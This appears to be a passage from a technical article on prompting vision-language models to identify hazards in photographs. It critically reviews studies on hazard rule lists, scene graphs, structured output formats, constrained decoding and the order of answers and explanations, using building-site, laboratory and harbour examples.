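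This matters so much because most of the rules don't apply to most of the pictures. A photograph of a crane, for example, still comes with a query about ladders. Across the dataset, "Not Applicable" is the right answer for 60% of the queries, "Complied" for 24% and "Violated" for 16%. A program that always answered "Not Applicable" would have an accuracy of about 0.60 and a macro-F1 of about 0.25. C1's accuracy of 0.447 is well below 0.60, so with C1 the model was evidently answering "Complied" or "Violated" for rules that didn't apply. It did so less often with C2.

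Fewer mistakes of this kind don't necessarily mean fewer missed hazards. If 16 of 100 queries involve a violation, a model might catch 12 of them with one prompt and raise 26 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.44. With another prompt, it might catch 9 and raise 7 false alarms. F1 would rise to 0.56, although the model would miss three more violations. Ng and colleagues report averages over the three answers, so C2 could have either helped or hurt the detection of violations. The word "clearly" is a concern because, if a worker half hides the open edge of a platform, a model could decide that the guardrail rule doesn't clearly apply and leave the hazard out.

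Something similar may have happened with LLaVA-Next. Its accuracy rose from 0.625 with C1 to 0.651 with C4, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.495 to 0.421. Too many "Not Applicable" answers would produce that pattern. The other three models, including the original LLaVA, had a higher macro-F1 with C4.

The test had 1,500 queries about 300 photographs, so a one-point difference, like that between C2 and C3, could easily be chance. E1 also goes back to the phrase "according to the rule set". Replacing that phrase between T2 and T3 had brought a gain of six points, so comparing E1 with C4 doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation.

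LLaVA-1.5-7B is so sensitive to wording that changing "according to" to "against" could add six points. A current model is unlikely to react as strongly. I expect the advice to say when a rule applies will remain useful even after the exact numbers no longer hold, because it removes an ambiguity that would also trouble a human inspector.

### More instructions for the same criteria

A second experiment also kept the criteria fixed and changed the rest of the prompt. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) asked three small open models to sort 1,243 pictures from a robot's camera by how dangerously close the robot was to the people around it, using four levels from minimum to high danger. ("Proxemic" refers to the distances people keep from one another.)

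All three prompts contained the same definitions of the danger levels. The simple prompt added a short description of the task, the moderate one added further instructions and limits on the output, and the advanced one also led the model through a chain of reasoning about visual cues.

| Prompt | Recall for high danger | Weighted F1, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.122 | 0.303 |
| Moderate | 0.196 | 0.263 |
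| Advanced | 0.316 | 0.249 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As the prompts got longer, the models found more of the high-danger scenes but did worse overall, as measured by weighted F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the four danger levels, with more weight for the more common ones). The most likely explanation is that longer prompts made the models answer "high" more often. In the most extreme case, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with some extra training found 79% of the high-danger scenes when given the advanced prompt, but its precision for that level was very low and it did badly on the other levels.

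The models also had to draw a box around the person in danger. The boxes overlapped that person no better when the models got the danger level right than when they got it wrong. Even the correct answers may therefore have depended little on the person in danger.

Rudas and Kuzmenko recommend neither configuration as a finished safety system. A gain in recall after adding instructions around a list of criteria needs the same check as a gain from the list itself. With the simple and moderate prompts, the models found fewer high-danger scenes than random guessing would have, so even doubling their recall left them close to chance.

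### Everyday words or official terms

Regulations use terms that rarely appear in ordinary captions, and a prompt writer has to decide whether to keep them. Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Construction*, tested this with GroundingDINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever in a picture matches a given object name. It doesn't write reports or judge danger, so the test concerns only whether a model can connect a phrase with something visible.

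The researchers collected 144 photographs of 48 objects found on building sites, three for each object. The object was prominent in one photograph, small in another, and partly hidden by other things in the third. They then searched for each object with five kinds of phrase.

| Phrase | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday name | Construction barrier | 0.448 | 0.752 | 0.561 |
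| Synonym | Barricade | 0.451 | 0.720 | 0.555 |
| Technical term | Impact barrier | 0.395 | 0.622 | 0.483 |
| Technical term, plural | Impact barriers | 0.347 | 0.657 | 0.454 |
| Official definition | "Energy-absorbing device installed in front of a rigid object..." | 0.230 | 0.496 | 0.314 |

Everyday names worked best, and the detector missed half of the objects when prompted with full definitions. Part of the drop may come from a change in meaning. An impact barrier absorbs the force of a crashing vehicle, which an ordinary construction barrier need not do, so a detector asked to find an impact barrier isn't entirely wrong to miss an ordinary one.

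Naming several objects in one prompt, much as a list of criteria does, raised recall indoors from 0.706 to 0.750 but lowered it outdoors, where the scenes were more cluttered, from 0.800 to 0.680. Precision also fell outdoors. When the researchers added the name of an object that wasn't in the picture, overall precision barely changed, but the detector sometimes applied the name to something else. In one photograph, it correctly found a generator but also labelled another object as a duct.

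A modern VLM has a much larger language model than GroundingDINO and probably handles technical terms better, but plain wording still does no harm. The question "Is a cable lying in water?" is easier to connect with the scaffold photograph than a clause about protecting electrical installations from moisture. If an official rule has to stay in the prompt for legal reasons, the user can put a plain version next to it.

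### How many items to include

A full set of building-site rules has far more than five items. If a model starts to skip some as the list grows, several short queries would be better than one long one.

Most of the recent evidence comes from text tasks in which a model must follow several constraints at once, such as a required format and a length limit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested stopped performing reliably beyond five or six constraints. In *ComplexIF* (2026), each of 14 models did worse with every added constraint.

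These results sound worse for long hazard lists than they are. In such tests, an answer passes only if it satisfies every constraint. If a model satisfies each one with probability q, and the constraints fail independently, its chance of passing with k constraints is

P(pass) = qᵏ

For q = 0.95, the pass rate is 0.77 with 5 constraints, 0.60 with 10 and 0.36 with 20. The model handles each constraint equally well in all three cases, so an inspector measuring recall would get 0.95 each time. A falling pass rate is therefore not proof that a longer list makes a model skip more items.

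*ComplexIF* makes this comparison directly. All the models passed more often than qᵏ predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. *ComplexIF* attributes this to some tasks being hard for every constraint in them, so the failures occur together. In these results, adding constraints, up to a total of three, did not seem to interfere with the others.

*LIFT* (2026) comes closer to testing interference. The researchers kept the number of constraints on one section of a document fixed and added constraints elsewhere in steps. Kimi K3's score on the section hardly changed, while GPT-5.5's fell by 1.5% per step and that of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, fell by 5.5%. If hazard lists have the same effect, a long list is a minor problem for a leading model but a serious one for the small models that a company might run on its own cameras.

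According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), earlier studies found that an instruction's position in the list also affects how well a model follows it, and that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance. A user who is especially worried about one item could therefore repeat it last. But none of these four papers tested hazard detection, and searching a photograph for a loose cable is a different task from obeying a word limit. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes a benchmark better suited to the question. It has 24,000 unsafe images and 10,000 deceptively similar safe ones, including some from building sites, and it measures how well each method performs as the rules become more complex.

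### One rule per query

Another approach is to give the model a separate query for each rule. Sahraoui (2025), in *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested this with two small models and one rule, that people on foot must wear basic protective equipment. On 100 photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B reached an F1 of 66.7 and Molmo-7B reached 61.5. In the study that first published the photographs, a much larger GPT model scored 32.2 on the same rule with a long prompt that covered all the rules. Sahraoui attributes the difference mainly to the short, single-rule prompts.

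The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the models and the selection of photographs changed along with the prompt. The selection matters a great deal because about half of the 100 photographs probably showed a violation. Three of the four recall figures that Sahraoui reports, 67.3%, 79.6% and 98.0%, correspond to 33, 39 and 48 out of 49. If 49 photographs showed a violation, a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 49% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 66, which is practically the same as Qwen's.

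In the original study, the GPT model found 76.4% of the violations with a precision of only 20.4%, which suggests that violations were much rarer there. High precision is harder to reach with any prompt when violations are rare. Testing whether one rule per query is better would require running the long and short prompts with the same model on the same photographs.

Sahraoui also asked the question in ten wordings and took the majority answer. Molmo's recall rose from 48.0% to 79.6%, but its precision fell from 85.7% to 58.2%. The rewording seems to have made the model more likely to answer yes, and an inspector would have to decide whether finding more violations is worth checking more false alarms.

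Checking each rule in a separate query also has drawbacks. Ten rules require ten requests per photograph, and each request can raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of questions about safe conditions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a completely safe site is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Asking about one rule at a time can also lead a model to leave out other dangers, so at least one open query is needed as well. Some systems instead keep the list of rules short by retrieving only those that suit the photograph.

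### Hazards that are not on the list

A closed list restricts the report to the items it contains. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to identify hazards "using ONLY the following categories" and lists four. After human review, the model's answers became the labels for a set of building-site photographs. Fixed categories make labels consistent and easy to count, but testing a model against these labels won't show whether it can identify other kinds of hazards.

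CompliVision's rules for building sites deal with cranes, fire, ladders, protective equipment and scaffolding. In the scaffold photograph, they cover the missing guardrail, the loose bricks and the missing hard hat. A model could apply every rule perfectly and still leave out two of the five hazards, because no rule mentions cables in water and none of the four scaffolding rules mentions the ground under the scaffold's feet.

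The labelling instructions have an odd gap. If a job requires a scaffold and the picture shows none, the correct answer for the scaffolding rules is "Not Applicable", so a missing scaffold isn't a violation even though a badly built one is. A separate set of rules on falls from height may still cover the hazard, but only if someone thought to include it.

So far, there is only indirect evidence of how often closed lists hide hazards that a model would otherwise report. Shin's radiology cases are a reason for concern, but a list of ten categories is much broader than a question about one nodule, so the effect may be much weaker. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test a closed list. They told the models to use their list "in addition to your existing knowledgebase", and they didn't score listed and unlisted hazards separately.

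Overall recall can conceal the problem. Suppose that a closed list raises recall on the listed hazards from 0.32 to 0.67, the averages in their experiment, and that the model never reports anything else. If a share u of all the hazards is missing from the list, then

overall recall = 0.67 × (1 − u)

This stays above the original 0.32 until u exceeds 0.52. A list could therefore omit half of the hazards on a site and still appear to improve the model. The omitted half would include the unusual dangers, which an inspector is most likely to forget when writing the list.

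The obvious way to make a VLM look beyond the listed hazards is to add the sentence that ends part C of the scaffold prompt, "Report any other danger as well." The sentence is sensible and easy to add, but no published experiment seems to have compared the same hazard list with and without it. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) reports the closest test. The researchers gave three VLMs, specially trained to inspect a robot's plans, some of the safety rules relevant to 30 new scenes and counted how many of the missing rules each could infer. All three did consistently well, but the test doesn't show whether one extra sentence in a prompt would make an ordinary VLM look for hazards outside its list.

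A simple, direct test would start with experts listing every hazard in a set of photographs. The researchers would then write criteria that deliberately leave out some of those hazards. Each model would receive the photographs with the bare prompt, with the closed list of criteria, and with the same list plus the extra item. Comparing recall on the omitted hazards across the three prompts would show how many the closed list causes a model to miss and how many of those the extra item recovers.

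## Describing the scene first and filling in a fixed format

Under Part D of the scaffold prompt, the model must describe the people, equipment and materials before it names any hazard, then fill in one entry per hazard. The description might help because the model's assessment of danger depends partly on its own text. In the pairs of nearly identical pictures discussed earlier, evidence of a hazard often weakened between the picture and the text that followed it. Once the model has written "the cable runs through the puddle", that evidence is in its text when it assesses the danger.

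### The scaffold as a scene graph

A scene graph is a description in a fixed structure. It lists the objects, notes the state of each one, and connects them through relations, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. A graph of the scaffold photograph might contain these relations, with states in brackets:

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Extension cable | runs through | Puddle |
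| Scaffold foot | rests on | Paving slab (broken) |
| Bricks (loose, stacked) | at the edge of | Middle platform |
| Middle platform | above | Footpath |
| Top platform (left side open) | above | Middle platform |
| Worker (bareheaded) | stands on | Ground |

The cable and the puddle are each harmless on their own, and only the relation between them creates a hazard. The brick hazard depends on two relations, one placing the bricks at an edge and the other placing a footpath below them.

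The missing guardrail and hard hat fit the structure less well, because a graph of visible objects has no entry for something that isn't there. The model has to record the absence as a state, such as "left side open". It will probably do this only if it already treats open edges as relevant, which is a reason to combine the description with a list of criteria.

### A laboratory test built from scene graphs

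In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built LabHazVision, a set of 1,207 artificial laboratory images, to measure how much a scene graph helps. They started from 404 written scenarios in an older benchmark. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a scene graph and labelled it hazardous only if the text described an actual failure, such as a spill or a torn glove. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped ten scenarios that a single image couldn't show.

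An image generator then drew five pictures from each remaining graph, in the style of a ceiling camera. In a check on 20 hazardous scenarios, 85% of the pictures drawn from graphs matched the scenario, compared with 35% of those drawn from ordinary captions. Finally, Gemini 3 Pro reviewed all 1,970 pictures and kept those in which it detected everything in the graph and exactly the listed hazards. That left 451 hazardous and 756 safe pictures.

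This last step makes the test easier for some models than for others. Gemini 3 Pro, which did the filtering, was also one of the seven models tested, so it had already removed many of the pictures it had trouble reading. In a sample of 394 pictures, it agreed with human reviewers on only 63.2% and rejected 125 that the humans had accepted.

The models had to label each scene as hazardous or safe, count the hazards and name them, all in JSON. Chakraborty and colleagues gave the models the image alone, the image with an instruction to write a scene graph first, the original graph without the image, or both the image and the original graph. The table gives the F1 score for the hazardous label. A format error is an answer that isn't valid JSON.

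| Model | F1, image only | F1, self-written graph | F1, supplied graph only | F1, image and supplied graph | Format errors, image only | Format errors, self-written graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 58.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 9.7% | 9.8% |
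| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Every model did best with the supplied graph alone. That graph comes from the same text as the label, so it may already describe the gloves as torn. The high scores therefore show that the models can recognize torn gloves as a hazard, and that most of their errors on the images came from describing the scene.

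F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.10 for Qwen, Mistral and Claude when they wrote their own graph, but did not improve for the two Gemini models. LLaVA, the weakest model, broke the format in about a third of its answers. Llama's apparent jump from 0.43 to 0.71 means very little, because 97.1% of its answers were invalid and the researchers calculated F1 only from the valid ones, which covered about 35 images.

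### More hazards found, and many more false alarms

The gains look different when precision and recall are considered separately. The false alarms and d′ in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall and from the numbers of hazardous and safe images.

| Model | Recall, image only → own graph | Precision, image only → own graph | False alarms on 756 safe images | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
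| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.52 → 0.76 | 0.98 → 0.80 | about 5 → 86 | 2.5 → 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 → 0.68 | 0.94 → 0.73 | about 14 → 113 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.81 | about 58 → 95 | 2.5 → 2.4 |

With its own graph, Qwen correctly flagged about 108 more hazardous images but also raised about 81 more false alarms. Its d′, which measures how well it tells hazardous images from safe ones, seems to have fallen. The d′ values are rough, especially for Qwen, whose starting value depends on about five false alarms. Still, the graph mainly made these models more likely to answer "hazardous", and a simpler instruction to be more cautious might have had the same effect. The models also became slightly worse at counting hazards, with Qwen's average error rising from 0.36 to 0.45 per image.

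Part of the problem may be the graph's "Hazard" attribute, where the model had to list each object's inherent risks, such as "flammable" or "breakable". A glass beaker is always breakable, and writing this down may make the model more likely to call the scene dangerous. When the researchers removed the attribute from supplied graphs, Qwen's precision rose from 0.79 to 0.92 and its recall barely changed, which fits this explanation. They didn't test a model-written graph without the attribute, which would be the obvious version to try first.

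### Training a model to write the graph

Small models often can't follow the graph prompt. The 0.8 and 2 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5 produced no valid answers with it. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained small models on the same steps, using a method they call SAGA (Scene-graph-Aware Guided Attention).

For each training image, the model writes eight answers, each with a scene graph followed by a verdict. An answer earns up to two points for marking the two parts correctly and two more for the right verdict. The training then compares each answer with the other seven:

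A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the answer's points, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the points for all eight answers. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. SAGA also penalizes the model when its attention falls outside the relevant part of the image while it writes the verdict.

| Model | F1, untrained, image only | F1, trained to write the graph | F1, full SAGA |
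|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training improved detection without the many false alarms that the prompt caused. On 256 test images, Qwen3.5-2B found about 64 of the 93 hazardous scenes after training, up from about 20, and raised about one false alarm on the 163 safe ones. On 21 real photographs from the web, it found 7 of the 13 hazardous scenes, up from 1, with no false alarms. These photographs mostly show a single obvious violation, so they are easier to judge than scenes in a working laboratory.

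The comparison leaves out a model trained on the same images to give only the verdict, so the gain could come mostly from seeing hundreds of labelled laboratories rather than from the graph. A model can also earn all four points with an invented graph, as long as its verdict is correct.

### What a required field does

A scene graph is one kind of output schema. A schema for the scaffold could have a required field for each criterion, such as *footing*, with a description of what is visible and a verdict. If a free-text report doesn't mention the footing, the reader can't tell whether the model assessed it as safe or didn't assess it at all. With a required field, the model has to write something about the footing, and a program can detect an answer that leaves it out.

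The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right. If the verdict comes first, the description can't influence it.

A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, or enforce it while the model writes. Enforcement, or constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the format:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) if x is allowed, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the field *verdict* allows only "safe" and "unsafe". For an image of a footing half hidden by a tarpaulin, the model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.5, "safe" 0.3 and "unsafe" 0.2. Blocking "unclear" and rescaling the rest raises "safe" to 0.6 and "unsafe" to 0.4. The result will be valid, and most likely "safe", although "unclear" was originally the most probable answer. Adding "not visible" to the allowed values solves this particular problem.

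If the format isn't enforced, some answers will be invalid, and the software needs a rule for handling them. Chakraborty and colleagues left invalid answers out of F1 and reported them separately. *FindIt* (2026), a benchmark in which VLMs draw boxes around objects, treats an unreadable answer as an empty list, so every object in the picture counts as missed. Under that rule, Llama's recall with the self-written graph would be below 8% even if each of its roughly 35 valid answers had correctly identified a hazardous scene.

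*FindIt*'s rule is sensible for scoring but dangerous in an inspection program, because an inspector who is shown an empty list can't tell a broken answer from a safe building site. When an answer is broken, the program should mark the photograph as unchecked and either try again or send it to a person.

### A vessel that stays put when the answer is invalid

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, a system for small autonomous vessels that combines a schema with a default. After an alarm, it chooses a short manoeuvre while a human operator on shore prepares to take control. Ordinary collision-avoidance software can steer around an object, but it can't interpret a flag that means divers are in the water.

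The system works in four steps:

1. A separate program marks the water in the camera image and proposes short, straight routes that stay clear of everything else.
2. It draws up to 15 of these routes on the image and numbers them. The number 0 means station-keeping, or holding the current position.
3. The VLM receives this image and must return JSON with five fields. Three are short texts about what it sees, what that implies and what to do. The others are the number of a route and a confidence value.
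4. The vessel follows the chosen route slowly, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

If the answer is late or invalid, or if no safe route exists, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. In tests with three answers per scene, it does the same when no route gets at least two votes. The model can only choose from routes that have already passed a check, so it can't steer the vessel onto a quay by inventing coordinates.

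The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. An image generator had added the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people per scene marked which routes were acceptable and which was best. A route counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them agreed.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
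|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort), three votes | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the route furthest to starboard (right) | 50% | 13% |

The advantage is encouraging but uncertain. With 40 scenes, the 95% interval is 52% to 80% for the 68% and 31% to 60% for holding position. The researchers also picked this model because it did best out of about twenty settings on the same scenes, so it would probably score somewhat lower on new ones.

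Holding position after an invalid answer is predictable and easy for an operator to understand, but it isn't always safe. The table also shows that people considered it acceptable in only 45% of the scenes, so the default would often be an action that most of them wouldn't have accepted.

In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen routes took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. In the best scene the vessel gained 19.5 metres, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, and in the worst it moved 0.9 metres closer. Christensen and colleagues also ran the whole system on a real vessel five times, with a diver flag and a manually triggered alarm. The system worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer.

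*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same design for a sidewalk robot, but with a different default. If the VLM's answer is late or invalid, the robot takes the route its ordinary planning software ranks highest. This makes sense for a robot that is usually in routine situations, where the planner alone did better than the VLM. Semantic Lookout, by contrast, starts only after an alarm, when the ordinary software may already be unable to handle the situation.

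### Fields filled without evidence

Valid JSON does not guarantee a correct answer. In the harbour tests, some answers recommended a sensible action, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without identifying the flag or person that made it necessary. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of answers, the average score was 0.16 for recognising the hazard and 0.33 for the proposed action. "Slow down" is reasonable advice in almost any harbour, so a model can fill in the *action* field without having understood the scene, and an operator who reads only that field could not tell.

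Other studies have also found that models can follow a format but get the content wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but that the best one got only 67.2% of the values right when the information was in images. In *FindIt*, models sometimes returned the four numbers requested for a box, but in the order they had learned in training. The program could read the answer, but the box was in the wrong place. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that requiring a fixed structure can lead models to invent objects that fit it.

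Requiring a field for evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the model can make up the evidence too. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tested eleven VLMs on 1,181 pairs of a picture and a request. Each model first replied normally, then in a separate query filled in JSON fields for the evidence in the text, the evidence in the picture, how the two relate, and what a safe reply would be. The models' ordinary replies had the right level of caution in 27.6% to 52.8% of cases. They achieved this and also named the right kind of risk and gave at least partly correct evidence in only 6.1% to 29.3% of cases.

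A second model, GPT-5.4, scored these answers without seeing the pictures, and agreed with human annotators on 84.3% of the evidence fields. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such low scores. A location field is easier to check than an evidence field, because software can draw the location on the photograph and an inspector can quickly see whether anything is there.

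### Whether a strict format lowers accuracy

The format might also make a model miss things, since it has to keep track of brackets and field names while it examines the picture. *Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) reports the best test of this with VLMs. The models had to work out what else in a picture must change after an edit. If a poster's "50% OFF" becomes "30% OFF", for example, the sale price next to it is wrong. Like hazard detection, this task requires the model to find things that nobody has pointed out.

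Gui ran 461 cases with prompts that differed only in output format. All three formats required the same four pieces of information, so the comparison isolates the effect of the format.

| Model | Recall, JSON | Recall, Markdown table | Recall, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o | 0.411 | 0.430 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.502 | 0.582 | 0.553 |
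| Mean | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.584 |

Every model had its lowest recall with JSON, but the drop from free text ranged from 1 percentage point for Claude to 9 for GPT-4o. A plain table did about as well as free text, which suggests that organising the answer doesn't in itself lower recall.

JSON isn't always worse. In *FindIt*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drew their best boxes in JSON, while GPT-5.4 did better in plain text. On CompliVision, JSON slightly raised macro-F1 but lowered accuracy. The schema's complexity probably matters too. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) reports that several small VLMs produced valid JSON in about 95% to 100% of cases when copying information from documents, which is much simpler than writing a scene graph of a laboratory.

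There is more evidence from text-only tasks, but it conflicts. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that six open models lost an average of 3.9 percentage points when the prompt asked for a structured format, and another 1.6 when software enforced it. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when asked for the format and often improved. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three open models for JSON barely lowered their scores, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same.

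The studies used different models and tasks, and they may also differ in how they score a correct answer in a broken format. Enforcing the format has an advantage if such answers count as wrong, because it repairs them, but that advantage disappears if a program can still extract the answer.

Fixed formats generally hurt weaker models more. On hard maths problems, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that using JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 28.0. When GPT-4o mini had to enter its answer directly into a set of fields, with no room for written reasoning, its accuracy was only 10%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may give wrong answers that fit the schema, which are harder to notice than broken JSON.

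Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in free text first, then convert that answer to the required format in a second request. For the scaffold, the first request would ask for a description and a list of hazards in ordinary sentences, and the second would ask the model to copy them into the fields *hazard* and *location*. This takes two requests per photograph, and the second answer may omit a hazard, so the inspector should keep the first. Letting a model reason before answering had a similar effect in their tests, so a current reasoning model may not need the second request.

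## Asking for an explanation

Part E of the scaffold prompt tells the model to explain what in the image shows each hazard and how it could injure someone. Users may request an explanation because they hope the model will judge more carefully if it has to give reasons, or because they want something to check the report against. An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the other.

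"Explain" can mean several things in a prompt, and the table shows three of them for the scaffold foot that rests on a broken paving slab.

| Request | Wording | Can the requested text change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first | "Think through what the scaffold is standing on, then answer: is the footing safe?" | Yes |
| Justify afterwards | "Is the footing safe? Answer, then explain why." | No |
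| Point to evidence | "Name the visible object or condition that shows the hazard, and where it is." | Only if it comes before the verdict |

Part E asks for evidence and a justification. With the fields from part D, the model fills in *hazard* before it explains anything, so the explanation can't affect whether the model reports that hazard.

### Why the order matters

Because a VLM writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

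p(answer) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | image, prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the model's first output, y₁, is the verdict "safe". Its probability depends on the image and the prompt, not on the explanation that follows. While justifying the verdict, the model may write that the slab is cracked, and even that the footing is unsafe. But it can't delete "safe", and a program that reads only the verdict will record the footing as safe.

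Asking for a justification may change a model's verdict, because the request is in the prompt and so comes before the verdict. This can happen even though the model writes the justification itself too late to affect the verdict.

In a list, a justification can also affect the items after it, because the model generates each item partly from the text it has already written. If it explains that the loose bricks could fall on people using the footpath, it may then report other hazards above the path. An explanation that ends with "the rest of the scaffold appears sound" could make it less likely to report further hazards there. The size of this effect in hazard lists is an open question.

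Many current models also reason before they begin their visible answer. Asking them to "answer, then explain" controls only the order of the visible text, and the verdict may already depend on lengthy hidden reasoning.

### Answering before and after reasoning

Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, compared the different orders directly. They collected 9,990 pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and wrote one true and two false statements about each. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement calls the object a ceremonial sword and the other calls it a hunting knife. The model judged each statement separately as true or false.

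Their measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate, covers only the pictures for which the model accepts the true statement:

rate = (A − B) / A

A is the share of pictures for which the model accepts the true statement, and B is the share for which it also rejects both false ones. If a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 pictures and gets all three statements right for 72, the rate is (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 0.20.

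One prompt asked for only the answer, another for the answer and then evidence, and a third for thinking steps and then the answer. Fanar-Oryx and AIN are models built especially for Arabic.

| Model | English: answer only | English: answer, then reason | English: reason first | Standard Arabic: answer only | Standard Arabic: answer, then reason | Standard Arabic: reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
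| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| AIN | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Answering first and then giving evidence produced the lowest rate for every model except Gemma, which did best when it reasoned first. Mousi and colleagues suggest that answering first keeps the model focused on the image, while reasoning first can lead it to other interpretations.

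The rate doesn't count true statements that the model rejects, so a model can lower it by answering "false" more often. The next table separates the two kinds of error for standard Arabic. The d′ values, calculated here from the published accuracies, measure how well the model tells true statements from false ones. Each cell gives the results for answer only, answer then reason, and reason first, in that order.

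| Model | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.88, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.09 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.14 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.74, 0.64, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.05, 0.22 | 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 |
| AIN | 0.95, 0.92, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.23, 0.46 | 1.9, 2.1, 0.7 |

For three of the four models, asking for evidence after the answer did not change d′. Their criterion shifted, so they accepted fewer false statements but also fewer true ones. If the statement were "The footing is unsafe", the same shift would mean fewer false alarms and more missed hazards. An inspector would be unlikely to want a shift like Fanar's, in which acceptance of true statements fell from 74% to 64%.

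Asking for reasoning first sharply lowered d′ for Fanar and AIN. Formatting may explain some of the drop, because the researchers counted every answer that broke the required format as wrong, and longer answers have more chances to break it. Fanar's figures are the least reliable, because the paper's significance tests give a much larger gap between two of the prompts in standard Arabic than its main results do.

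### Correct judgements that reasoning reversed

Mousi and colleagues print three cases in which Qwen3-VL-32B was right when it answered first and wrong when it reasoned first.

- A doll holds a metal pitcher and an orange item. The reasoning decided that the orange part was attached to the pitcher, so there was only one object.
- Star anise is visible in a chicken biryani, and the statement adds that it is common in Middle Eastern cooking. The reasoning noted the star anise but argued that the spice is more typical of South and East Asia.
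- Colourful lanterns are the most prominent decoration on a ceiling. The reasoning mentioned the lanterns, then chose the carved wood because it covers more area.

In the last two cases, the model detected what it needed but then applied a stricter test than the statement required. With hazards, a model might similarly detect a cracked paving slab but respond that the crack is probably superficial, or respond that a scaffold would already have fallen if its footing were bad.

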